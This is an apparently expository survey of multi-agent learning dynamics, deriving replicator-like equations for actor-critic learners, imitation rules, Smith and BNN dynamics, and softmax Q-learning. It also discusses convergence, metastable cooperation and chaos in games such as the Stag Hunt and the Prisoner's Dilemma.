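Many algorithms learn two things at once. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor uses the estimates to adjust the policy. If the critic's step size β is much larger than the actor's step size α, we can analyze the two separately, with a simpler equation for each. On the critic's timescale, the policies hardly change, so each estimate converges to the action's expected payoff against the opponents' current policies. On the actor's timescale, the critic has already converged, so we can replace the estimates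 with the true expected payoffs.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* uses this argument to derive a replicator equation with an added exploration term for actor-critic learners. When the step sizes αₙ and βₙ shrink, the argument requires αₙ/βₙ to tend to zero, as it does for αₙ = 1/n and βₙ = 1/n^0.6.

The separation is weakest for rare actions. A critic that updates only the action just played learns the value of action i at a rate of about βxᵢ per round, so α must be small compared with βxᵢ, not just with β. Suppose β = 0.01 and α = 0.0001. If the agent plays an action half the time, the estimate adjusts in about 200 rounds, or 0.02 units of the actor's time. If it plays the action with probability 0.005, the adjustment takes about 20,000 rounds, or two units, and the other agents' policies may have changed substantially by then. Bauer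 and colleagues also raise the practical objection that the designer has to track the timescales and keep them far enough apart.

The same reasoning applies when one agent learns much faster than the other, and the difference in speed can change the outcome. In the Stag Hunt, suppose one agent starts by hunting stag with probability 0.9. If both agents learn at the same speed, the pair ends at stag only if the partner starts above roughly 0.35. If the partner learns much faster, it adapts while the first agent's probability is still near 0.9, so the pair ends at stag almost wherever the partner starts. If the partner learns much more slowly, the pair ends at stag only if the partner starts above 2/3. When the speeds differ this much, the slow agent's starting policy decides the outcome, and a third of the square's area leads to stag, compared with about 26 percent at equal speeds.

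### Conditions that practical algorithms break

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi argue in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that averaged equations capture general trends but can disagree with what individual agents do in training. They point to features that the classical replicator equation omits, including exploration, experience replay and neural networks. They instead measure stability on the noisy trajectories of actual runs. This works for algorithms that have no tractable equation, but it requires running them first.

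Experience replay, which trains an agent on stored rounds, breaks the assumption that the expected change depends only on the current state. In Matching Pennies with α = 0.001, a buffer of 100,000 rounds spans about eight small loops. Over those loops the column player's policy averages close to 1/2, so a row player who learns from the whole buffer finds almost no payoff gap between heads and tails, even if the column player currently favours tails. Adding the buffer to the state restores the assumption in principle, but the resulting system is too large to plot or solve.

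The assumption of bounded noise fails for algorithms that divide a reward by the probability of the action that earned it. Exp3, a standard method for bandit problems, does this so that its estimates are correct on average for every action. When an action has probability 0.001, a reward of 1 becomes an estimate of 1,000, with a variance of 999. Forcing the agent to play every action with some minimum probability bounds the noise, but it also makes the agent keep playing inferior actions.

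The drift is not smooth when a small change in the estimates makes the policy jump. An ε-greedy learner plays the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random choices, so its policy jumps when a different action's estimate becomes the highest. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast") switches from a small step size to a large one when the agent seems to be losing. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) extends the limit-set theorem to such cases by allowing a set of directions at a point instead of a single one. Several solutions may then start from the same state, which makes the prediction weaker. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues, WoLF-PHC deteriorated unexpectedly in games with more dimensions while their simpler rule kept converging, although the comparison doesn't show that the switching was the cause.

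Finally, an agent has to keep sampling every action for its estimates to follow the others' policies. Bloembergen and colleagues note that even the single-agent convergence proof for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, requires enough updates of every action in every state. A purely greedy learner in the Stag Hunt may hunt stag once, meet a hare hunter, record a value of 1 and never try stag again, even if its partner later switches to stag. Exploration doesn't help if it fades too quickly. An agent that explores with probability 1/n² in round n explores fewer than two times on average over an infinite run.

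## Imitation rules that produce replicator dynamics

The replicator equation also describes large populations whose members copy one another. Each member holds a single action instead of a list of probabilities, and the share of the population using each action changes over time.

In pairwise proportional imitation, each member of the population reconsiders its action at random times, on average once per unit of time, by comparing its payoff with that of another member chosen at random. If the other member earned more, it copies that member's action with probability κ times the difference in payoffs, where κ is small enough to keep this probability below 1. Otherwise it keeps its own. *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) credits this rule to Helbing in 1992 and Schlag in 1998.

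Write [a]₊ for a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Members who switch to action i add to its share, and those who abandon it reduce its share:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢκ[fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − Σⱼ xᵢxⱼκ[fⱼ − fᵢ]₊

= κxᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

= κxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

The second line holds because [a]₊ − [−a]₊ = a for any number a, and the third holds because the shares sum to 1. The result is the replicator equation at κ times its usual speed. With two populations, members copy only others in the same role, and the same steps give the two-population equations.

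The derivation uses expected payoffs, but the result also holds if members compare the payoffs from their latest game. In the Stag Hunt with 80 percent stag hunters, hunting stag earns 3.4 on average and hunting hare earns 3. Payoffs range from 1 to 4, so let κ = 1/3. When a hare hunter meets a stag hunter, the stag hunter has earned 4 with probability 0.8, and the hare hunter then copies him with probability 1/3. The stag hunter has earned 1 with probability 0.2, and he then copies the hare hunter with probability 2/3. The net flow toward stag hunting per meeting is 0.8/3 − 0.4/3 = 0.4/3, which is κ times the difference in expected payoffs. As with Cross learning, the rule is linear in payoffs, so random variation in payoffs doesn't change the average flow.

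### Which imitation rules never lower payoffs

A simpler rule is to copy anyone who did better. In the same Stag Hunt, hare hunters copy every stag hunter they meet who earned 4, and stag hunters who earned 1 copy every hare hunter they meet. The share of stag hunters, x, changes at rate x(1 − x)(2x − 1), so stag spreads from any share above 1/2. Between 1/2 and 2/3, stag spreads even though it earns less than hare on average. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) reports that this rule and the replicator dynamics have the same number of rest points in two-action games, with the same stability. The rest points can still be in different places. In this game, the mixed rest point is at 1/2 under this rule and at 2/3 under the replicator dynamics.

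In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), Schlag asked which rules avoid this kind of error. In the model, each person repeatedly picks an action with an uncertain payoff between a known minimum and maximum. Between rounds, each person sees one other person's action and latest payoff, and forgets everything from earlier rounds. For any two people, each is equally likely to observe the other. Schlag calls a rule improving if, when everyone uses it, the population's expected average payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and whichever actions are in use.

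The main theorem says that a rule is improving exactly when it meets two conditions:

- People switch only to an action they have just observed.
- When users of two different actions observe each other, the probability that the first switches minus the probability that the second switches equals σ times the second's payoff minus the first's. The constant σ may depend on the pair of actions, but it must lie between 0 and 1/R, where R is the maximum payoff minus the minimum.

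The first condition is necessary because an unobserved action might always pay the minimum. The second is necessary because the rule must respond correctly to expected payoffs, although agents see only single payoffs. Copying anyone who did better violates the second condition. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.2, while a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky action has the higher mean, 0.4, but when users of the two actions compare payoffs, the safe user does better 60 percent of the time, so a large population drifts towards the safe action. Under proportional imitation with κ = 1, the net flow towards the risky action is 0.4·0.8 − 0.6·0.2 = 0.2 per meeting, which equals the difference in means.

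Schlag then compares the improving rules by their expected gain. Each pair of actions contributes an amount proportional to σ times the squared difference in their mean payoffs, so the best rules have σ = 1/R for every pair. Several rules reach this value, but proportional imitation with κ = 1/R is the only one under which individuals never copy someone who did worse. Among these rules, it also results in the fewest switches and the lowest variance in the population's average payoff in the next round.

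Another of these best rules ignores the other person's payoff. A member who earned r copies whoever it meets with probability (maximum payoff − r)/R, so those with low payoffs switch most often. When this rule is used in the derivation above, the maximum payoff cancels between the inflow and the outflow, which again leaves the replicator equation. Schlag notes that Björnerstedt and Weibull used a variant of this rule, called imitation driven by dissatisfaction, in 1993. *Riemannian game dynamics* cites their 1996 paper, *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, as an early source for deriving imitative dynamics from individual switching rules.

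The two rules cause different amounts of switching. At the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, a member who meets someone using the other action copies that action with probability 2/9 under proportional imitation and 1/3 under dissatisfaction. The flows between the actions balance under both rules, but members switch 50 percent more often under dissatisfaction, which adds noise in a finite population.

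*Which one should I imitate?* extends Schlag's problem to people who observe two others. The best rule is then a variant of proportional imitation, and the population follows an aggregate monotone dynamic. In a single population, this dynamic is the replicator equation running at a speed that may depend on each strategy's current share.

### Large finite populations

The error bound from Benaïm and Weibull applies to imitation when members of a large population revise one at a time. Benaïm and Weibull also show that if the equation's solution enters an attractor's basin, the population will come within any chosen distance of that attractor by a fixed time, with a probability that approaches one exponentially as N grows. For example, a large Stag Hunt population that starts with 80 percent stag hunters will almost certainly reach a state where nearly everyone hunts stag.

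If everyone revises at once, as in Schlag's model, a large population follows a discrete-time version of the replicator equation. The shares then change in steps, and large steps can again lead to chaos. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) modifies proportional imitation so that the shares become chaotic in a family of two-action games.

### The Fermi rule

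The Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics, replaces the straight line of proportional imitation with an S-shaped curve. A member who earns fᵢ copies one who earns fⱼ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λ(fⱼ − fᵢ))).

The constant λ is the intensity of selection. Members copy an equally successful action half the time and sometimes copy a worse one. Unlike proportional imitation, the rule needs no limit on payoffs, because the probability of copying is always between 0 and 1.

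In a two-action game, subtracting the flow in one direction from the flow in the other gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · [1/(1 + e^(−λg)) − 1/(1 + e^(λg))]

= x(1 − x) · tanh(λg/2).

The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as the payoff gap g, so the better action still spreads. When λg is small, tanh(λg/2) is close to λg/2, and the population follows the replicator equation at λ/2 times its usual speed. When λg is large, tanh(λg/2) is close to 1 or −1, and a bigger gap hardly speeds up the change. In a Prisoner's Dilemma population, the gap runs from −1 when everyone defects to −2 when everyone cooperates. This doubling of the gap doubles its effect in the replicator equation, but increases its effect under the Fermi rule by only 65 percent with λ = 1 and by almost nothing with λ = 10.

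With two populations, this change of speed can alter the final outcome. Suppose one population in the Stag Hunt starts with 90 percent stag hunters. The share the other population needs for both to end at stag drops from roughly 35 percent to 4/13, about 31 percent, under the Fermi rule with very large λ. The log-odds of hunting stag then rise or fall at the same speed in both populations.

With three or more actions, an action can even shrink under the Fermi rule while it grows under the replicator equation. Suppose 60 percent of a population use an action that earns 8, 20 percent use one that earns 7, and 20 percent use one that earns 0. The average is 6.2, so the action that earns 7 grows under the replicator equation. It shrinks under the Fermi rule with large λ, because its users meet three times as many members who earn more as members who earn less.

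These calculations assume that members compare expected payoffs. If they compare single payoffs, the curve of the Fermi rule creates the problem Schlag identified. In the example of the safe and risky actions, the rule favours the risky action when λ = 1 but the safe one when λ = 10.

### What each rule needs to know

A Cross learner needs only its own reward, so it can learn while playing against a single opponent. An imitator doesn't need to store probabilities, but it has to observe another agent in the same role. Two agents learning Matching Pennies have no one to copy, because their payoffs are opposed. Imitation suits settings with many comparable agents, as when a training method copies network weights between agents.

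| Rule | Information used for an update |
|---|---|
| Cross learning | own reward |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | own payoff, another member's action |
| Proportional imitation, Fermi rule | own payoff, another member's action and payoff |
| Smith dynamics | own payoff, payoff of any available action |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics | population's average payoff, payoff of any available action |

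The last two rows are innovative dynamics, which can introduce an action that nobody currently uses.

### Bringing back unused actions

Neither Cross learning nor imitation can bring back an action with a share of zero, such as defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma population where everyone cooperates.

In the Smith dynamics, a revising member picks a candidate from the list of actions instead of meeting another member. It switches with a probability proportional to how much more the candidate earns than its current action. With two actions, x changes at rate (1 − x)g when g is positive and xg when g is negative, where x is the share of members playing the first action and g is that action's payoff minus the other's. At full cooperation g is −2, so defection appears immediately. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics compare the candidate's payoff with the population average instead of the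 current action's payoff.

Rare actions also recover faster under the Smith dynamics than under the replicator equation. If a row player in Matching Pennies plays heads with probability 0.01 against a column player who always plays heads, that probability rises at a rate of 0.99 under the Smith dynamics and 0.0099 under the replicator equation.

This help for rare actions can keep strictly dominated actions in use, meaning those that earn less than some other action whatever everyone else does. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. So if an action always earns at least d less than another, where d is positive, its share shrinks exponentially relative to the other's and it dies out.

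Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, show that innovative dynamics don't guarantee that dominated actions die out. They start from Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win worth 1 and a loss costing 2, which makes both the Smith and BNN dynamics cycle instead of settling. They then add a fourth action, a twin of scissors with identical payoffs. Members who leave rock or paper choose scissors and the twin equally often, and users of scissors and the twin abandon them at the same rate, so the two shares become equal. When the twin's payoff is then reduced by a small amount d, scissors dominates it. But whenever scissors does well, the twin also does better than rock or paper, so it keeps attracting users.

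In their numerical results, the twin's share repeatedly reaches at least 10 percent for d up to 0.31 under the Smith dynamics and up to 0.14 under BNN. It still reaches 1 percent at d = 0.66 under Smith and at d = 0.22 under BNN. The twin does better under the Smith dynamics because members with very low payoffs switch to it even when it earns less than the average.

Their general theorem covers all dynamics that meet four conditions: they change continuously with payoffs and shares, move in a direction positively correlated with payoffs, stop only at Nash equilibria, and, when away from equilibrium, introduce any unused action that is a best response. For any such dynamics, there is a game in which a dominated action survives from most starting points. The action survives only if play keeps moving, because these dynamics can settle only at Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the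 Smith and BNN dynamics still eliminate cooperation.

The theorem doesn't apply to the replicator equation because the equation can stop at states that aren't equilibria, such as full cooperation. But Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the dominated twin can survive under a mixture of 90 percent replicator and 10 percent Smith dynamics. An agent that mostly imitates and occasionally tries something new may therefore lose the protection against dominated strategies that pure imitation gives.

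Pure imitation can also fail if it favours rare actions, as Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, demonstrate. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple example. Suppose that each revising member meets two others and considers switching if at least one of them uses the other action. It then switches with probability (5 − own payoff)/5, as in imitation driven by dissatisfaction. The share of cooperators changes at a rate proportional to

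x(1 − x)(3 − 14x + 7x²),

so cooperation settles at about 24 percent, even though defection always earns more. Meeting two people gives a rare action more chances to be noticed relative to its share. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated actions can also survive when members compare payoffs directly, but in a single population this again requires play that never settles.

### Learning with innovative dynamics

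Zhang and colleagues turn innovative dynamics into an algorithm for individual agents. The agent calculates the average reward for each action from its buffer of recent rounds. It puts these averages into the Smith or BNN formula in place of the expected payoffs, then moves its policy a small step in the resulting direction.

In tests with a step size of 0.00001 and a buffer of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm's policies closely followed the equations and approached equilibrium in Matching Pennies and a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal stakes. The replicator equations, by contrast, cycle in these games.

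In a second experiment, an agent played Rock-Paper-Scissors against itself while the stakes gradually changed, which moved the equilibrium. Cross learning and both versions of the new algorithm performed equally well at first. As the stakes changed, Cross learning drifted towards the edge of the policy space, where it rarely tried some of its actions. After 2.1 million steps, it was further from equilibrium than a uniformly random policy, as measured by how much players could gain by switching to their best responses. The new algorithm stayed close to equilibrium throughout. The Smith version approached equilibrium faster, but the BNN version eventually came closer.

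These tests use zero-sum games, which suit innovative dynamics. The second experiment compares the algorithm only with Cross learning. The tests don't examine whether a dominated action would survive.

The algorithm can also fail to bring back unused actions. If an action doesn't appear in the buffer, the agent assigns it an average reward of 0. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate. Each records an average of 3 for cooperation and 0 for defection, so neither ever tries defecting, although the Smith and BNN equations would introduce it immediately. Subtracting 4 from every payoff leaves both equations unchanged, but cooperation now earns −1, defection still counts as 0, and the agents begin to defect.

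## Q-learning with softmax exploration

Cross learners and imitators adjust their behaviour directly. A Q-learner, which follows an algorithm that Watkins devised for single agents, instead estimates what each action is worth and derives its policy from those estimates. In a game without states, it stores one value Qᵢ for each action. After playing action i and earning r, it updates that value alone:

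Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ).

Each value is a running average of the action's rewards, with more weight on recent ones. A softmax then turns the values into a policy:

xᵢ = e^(Qᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(Qₖ/T).

The temperature T controls exploration, and every action always keeps a nonzero probability. An agent that values two actions at 3 and 1 picks the better one 55 percent of the time at T = 10, 88 percent at T = 1 and almost always at T = 0.2.

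### Deriving the equation

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts derived a replicator-like equation for these learners in *A Selection-Mutation Model for Q-learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2003). Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, give a short version of the derivation. They assume that the agent samples its actions many times between updates and then moves every value towards its action's average reward. In the limit of small steps this gives

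dQᵢ/dt = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ),

where uᵢ is again the expected payoff of action i against the opponent's current policy. Differentiating the softmax shows how the policy responds when the values change:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ/T) [dQᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dQⱼ/dt].

Inserting the value update gives

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/T) [uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ − Σⱼ xⱼ(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)].

The values still appear, but only as differences, and the policy already determines those. Dividing one softmax probability by another gives xᵢ/xⱼ = e^((Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/T), so Qᵢ − Qⱼ = T ln(xᵢ/xⱼ). With time measured in units of T/α rounds, the result is

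dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ] − T xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xᵢ/xⱼ).

With two actions, the log-odds of the first one change at rate

g − T ln[x/(1 − x)],

where g is the payoff gap. At T = 0 this is the replicator equation from the first section.

The change of time units hides the fact that the policy moves by an amount proportional to α/T in a single round. An agent with a lower temperature T therefore needs a smaller α to stay close to the equation. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, observed this in simulations of agents who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as bids in an auction.

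### Selection, entropy and quantal response

The first term of the equation is replicator selection. The second pushes the policy towards uniform play by raising its entropy, −Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ. Entropy is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when it picks all actions equally often. The title of the 2003 paper likens this push to mutation. Galstyan argues that the second term has no direct counterpart in population biology, because it comes from the softmax.

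*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2003) derives the same two terms from a slightly different learning rule. Its agents add up payoffs instead of averaging them, forget a fraction α of the total each round, and multiply the totals by a constant β before applying the softmax. The ratio α/β replaces the temperature, so forgetting has the same effect on the dynamics as exploring.

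At a rest point where every action has positive probability, uᵢ − T ln xᵢ must be the same for all actions, which means

xᵢ = e^(uᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(uₖ/T).

Each agent plays a softmax response to the other's actual policy, a state economists call a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. As T falls to zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as T grows, they approach uniform play.

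The same equation is also an ordinary replicator equation for a different game. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) proves this by replacing the payoff uᵢ with uᵢ − T ln xᵢ, up to a constant that has no effect. The added term is a bonus that is larger for rarer actions. At T = 1, the bonus is 4.6 for an action with probability 0.01 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate 1 percent of the time, the payoff for cooperating is about 1 lower than for defecting in the original game but about 3.6 higher in the altered game, so cooperation rises.

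### Rest points in the three games

When both agents use the same policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, a rest point is a solution of g = T ln[x/(1 − x)]. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equation is −(1 + x) = T ln[x/(1 − x)]. The left side decreases with x and the right side increases, so there is exactly one solution at every temperature. In the Stag Hunt, the equation is 3x − 2 = T ln[x/(1 − x)]. Both sides increase with x, so there can be more than one solution. The table also includes Matching Pennies, where the equilibrium is uniform play. Exploration does not move this equilibrium because uniform play already has the highest possible entropy.

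| Game | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperate | 22.7% | 0.65% |
| Stag Hunt, stag | 19.6% | 0.005%, 73% or 99.3% |
| Matching Pennies, heads | 50% | 50% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration makes both players better off. At T = 1, each earns about 1.63 per round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. But neither has learned to cooperate in any useful sense, since each would earn more by exploring less if the other did not change its strategy.

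Exploration also ends the cycling in Matching Pennies. Near the equilibrium, the policies circle it while their distance from it shrinks at rate T. With T = 0.05, the distance falls by almost half during each loop of 12.6 time units. Kianercy and Galstyan prove more generally that, for two players with two actions each, the area of a small region of starting points in log-odds coordinates shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. The area inside a closed loop would stay constant, so no closed loop can exist and every path must end at a rest point. They suspect that the lasting cycles reported earlier in such games were actually slow convergence.

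### Heating and cooling a Stag Hunt

At T = 0.2 the 73 percent rest point of the Stag Hunt is unstable. Two agents with the same policy end up hunting stag if they start above it and hare if they start below it. As the temperature rises slowly, the unstable point and the 99.3 percent point move towards each other. They meet where the two sides of the rest-point equation touch without crossing, which requires equal slopes, 3 = T/[x(1 − x)]. Together with the rest-point equation, this gives T ≈ 0.32 and x ≈ 0.88. Above that temperature both points are gone, a change called a saddle-node bifurcation. The agents then fall from hunting stag 88 percent of the time to the only remaining rest point, where they hunt stag about 0.2 percent of the time.

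Lowering the temperature does not return the agents to the stag equilibrium. The surviving rest point exists at every temperature, and the agents follow it from nearly even play at very high temperatures to playing stag 20 percent of the time at T = 1, 2 percent at T = 0.5 and 0.005 percent at T = 0.2. Practitioners often start with high exploration and reduce it gradually so that agents don't commit too early. In this game, that procedure reliably leads to the equilibrium with a payoff of 3 instead of 4, whatever the agents believed at the start.

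Leonardos and Piliouras show that in two-action coordination games where both players prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration followed by a return to zero leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In this game that is hare, which earns 3 against an opponent who plays both actions equally often, while stag earns 2.5. Only one agent needs to explore. If the row player's temperature is very high, it hunts stag half the time and the column player switches to hare, so by the time the row player's temperature falls, its opponent is hunting hare.

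The effect can be good or bad. If the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the higher payoff, a burst of exploration moves agents who are stuck at the worse equilibrium to the better one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any given factor, some game produces a larger gain or loss. When the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome depends on how much each explores and when. Researchers designed lenient Q-learning, which ignores many low rewards, for coordination problems like the Stag Hunt.

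Kianercy and Galstyan found that when the two agents have different temperatures, some games with a single Nash equilibrium have extra rest points that correspond to no equilibrium of the game. These points exist only over a middle range of temperatures and disappear when both agents explore very little.

### Stale values of rare actions

The derivation assumed that the agent updates every value at the same rate. Real Q-learning updates only the value of the action just played, so the expected change in one round is

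αxᵢ(uᵢ − Qᵢ).

The factor xᵢ, which slows a critic's estimates in the same way, doesn't move the rest points, since the change in Qᵢ is still zero exactly when Qᵢ = uᵢ. But the policy's motion now depends on the values themselves, not just their differences, so an equation in the policies alone can't describe it.

Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma both cooperate with probability 0.9 at temperature T = 1. Cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 4.6. The policy fixes the difference between the two Q-values at about 2.2, but not their level, which determines how the policy changes next.

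| Value of cooperating, value of defecting | Expected change in each | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, −1.1 | +1.44α, +0.57α | rises |
| 6.1, 3.9 | −3.06α, +0.07α | falls |

In the first row, both values are too low, and defection's value is further off. But the agents cooperate nine times as often as they defect, so the value of cooperating rises faster and cooperation becomes more likely. The replicator-like equation predicts that cooperation falls in both rows.

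*An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games* (Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel, 2006) presents evolutionary equations as a way to predict the paths of Q-learners and choose their parameters. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) states that the 2003 derivation implicitly assumed simultaneous updates, and that some later work continued to use its equation for ordinary Q-learning without mentioning the mismatch.

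### Frequency-adjusted Q-learning

Kaisers and Tuyls identified the problem in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which uses an idea that Leslie and Collins had applied in 2005, divides the step size by the probability of the action played:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α·min(β/xᵢ, 1)·(r − Qᵢ).

Here β is a small constant. The agent plays action i with probability xᵢ and then takes a step proportional to 1/xᵢ, so the two factors cancel and the expected change is αβ(uᵢ − Qᵢ) for every action, as the derivation assumed. Bloembergen and colleagues list two proofs that the algorithm converges in games with two players and two actions, one by Kaisers and Tuyls and one by Kianercy and Galstyan. The second is the shrinking-area argument, which applies to the differential equation, not the noisy algorithm.

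The minimum in the formula limits the size of each step, but the cancellation fails for any action whose probability is below β. At the hare equilibrium of the Stag Hunt with T = 0.2, the probability of hunting stag is about 0.000045. To match the equation there, β would have to be below this value, and all learning would slow down accordingly.

Agents can also collect a batch of rounds under a fixed policy and then update every value from the batch's average rewards. In 2019, Barfuss and colleagues derived a discrete-time version of the equation for such learners. Goll and colleagues report that it matched simulations with batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not with smaller batches.

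### What incremental Q-learning does

Goll and colleagues instead kept the original algorithm and built a model to fit it. The model replaces each random update with its expected value, including the factor xᵢ, and tracks all four action values of the two agents. It also includes the discount factor γ from Watkins's algorithm, which has been left out so far. The agent moves the value of the action it played towards r + γ·max Q instead of r, where max Q is its highest current value and γ represents the probability the agent assigns to another round. In a game without states, the term γ·max Q adds the same amount to every action's target, so it cancels out of the replicator-like equation and leaves the rest points of the policies unchanged.

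They tested the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used throughout these examples, T = 1 and α = 0.01. With γ = 0, the learners followed different paths from those in the equation but ended near the predicted 22.7 percent cooperation. With γ = 0.8, the results differed greatly from the prediction. In one run, the agents initially cooperated with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, and each agent's two starting Q-values averaged zero. They seemed to settle on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed, and after an intermediate phase the policies began to oscillate and never stopped. The equation predicts convergence within a few hundred rounds.

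The cooperative phase lasts long because the agents rarely update their value for defecting. While both agents cooperate, the value of cooperating rises towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The target for defecting is higher, at 5 + 0.8·15 = 17, but the value of defecting changes only when an agent defects, and then moves only 1 percent of the way to the target. If it is still 1 when the value of cooperating has reached 15, an agent defects about once in 1.2 million rounds. Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable, meaning that it lasts very long but isn't an equilibrium. Agents whose values all started high didn't go through this phase, because lower-than-expected rewards soon reduced the value of whichever action they played most.

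The oscillations come from the same lag. Suppose one agent almost always defects and the other cooperates about a quarter of the time. The first agent rarely tries cooperating, so its value for cooperating is out of date and catches up slowly. Once it catches up, the first agent cooperates more, which raises the second agent's rewards. The second agent mostly defects, so its value for defecting rises first and its cooperation drops to almost nothing. That lowers what the first agent can earn, its two values move closer together, and it cooperates even more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats.

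In the model, all paths lead to the rest point when the discount factor γ is below about 0.75. Above that, a stable cycle surrounds the rest point, and agents with even slightly different starting policies end up on the cycle. The importance of this result depends on whether a stateless game should have a discount factor at all. Many studies set it to zero, and then learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma neither keeps oscillating nor ends at a different point. But the result shows that two million rounds of steady cooperation do not prove that the agents have reached an equilibrium, which also matters for pricing algorithms that seem to collude.

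### When exploration guarantees convergence

The remaining results concern the replicator-like equation, so they apply more to frequency-adjusted or batch learners than to incremental ones. In some classes of games, including potential games and zero-sum games, any positive temperature is enough for convergence. In a potential game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, rises or falls with each player's gain from changing its own action. Leonardos and Piliouras show that the potential plus each agent's entropy, weighted by that agent's temperature, rises along every path until the agents reach quantal response equilibria. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove convergence for zero-sum games and for networks of agents whose games are zero-sum overall.

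Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, have a condition that works in every game. With N agents, the dynamics converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's temperature satisfies

T > δ(N − 1).

δ is the largest change in any action's payoff that one opponent can cause by switching actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the opponent switches from cooperating to defecting, the payoff to defecting falls from 5 to 1 and the payoff to cooperating falls from 3 to 0, so δ = 4 and the condition is T > 4. The condition is T > 3 in the Stag Hunt and T > 1 in Matching Pennies.

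These thresholds are far higher than the three games need for a single rest point. The Stag Hunt has one above T ≈ 0.32, and the other two games have one at every temperature. At T = 4, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate about 41 percent of the time, which is close to choosing at random. For ten agents with the same δ, the theorem would require temperatures above 36. Agents at such high temperatures are predictable because they are almost indifferent to their payoffs. Hussain and colleagues also give conditions under which agents earn more in total when the dynamics never settle than they would at the equilibrium.

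The factor N − 1 reflects a worst case in which everyone affects everyone else. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, study agents who play separate two-player games with each of their neighbours in a network. Payoffs are random, and the correlation between opponents' payoffs ranges from −1 (zero-sum games) to 0. The temperature needed for stability depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. A ring in which everyone has two neighbours can therefore grow indefinitely without becoming less stable, while a network that connects every pair cannot. Games further from zero-sum need more exploration. The calculation assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours and is exact only as the number of actions goes to infinity, but simulations with finite games agreed with it.

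### Chaos in large games

The shrinking-area proof doesn't extend to games with more than two actions. Exploration still shrinks the volume of every region of starting points, but in three or more dimensions the region can stretch and fold as it shrinks, so that nearby paths separate. Sato and Crutchfield found periodic, intermittent and chaotic play in versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has only three actions.

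In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked how common such behaviour is. They generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player and simulated agents that follow the rule with memory loss α and softmax constant β. Some pairs converged to fixed policies, while others cycled or became chaotic. Which of these occurred depended largely on the correlation between the two players' payoffs and on the ratio α/β, which acts as the temperature. Learning was mostly stable in games close to zero-sum when agents forgot quickly, and mostly unstable when payoffs were uncorrelated and memories were long. Galla and Farmer suggest that the chaotic motion can have so many dimensions that no learner could predict its opponent from past play with a reasonable amount of data.

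The simulated agents updated every action in every round using exact expected payoffs, so neither noise nor stale values can be the cause. This also limits how far the result applies to agents who learn from samples. In the most complex case, the probability of an action sometimes fell to 10⁻⁷² between periods of frequent play. An incremental Q-learner would never play such an action again, so the action's value would stay fixed and the next period of frequent play would not occur.

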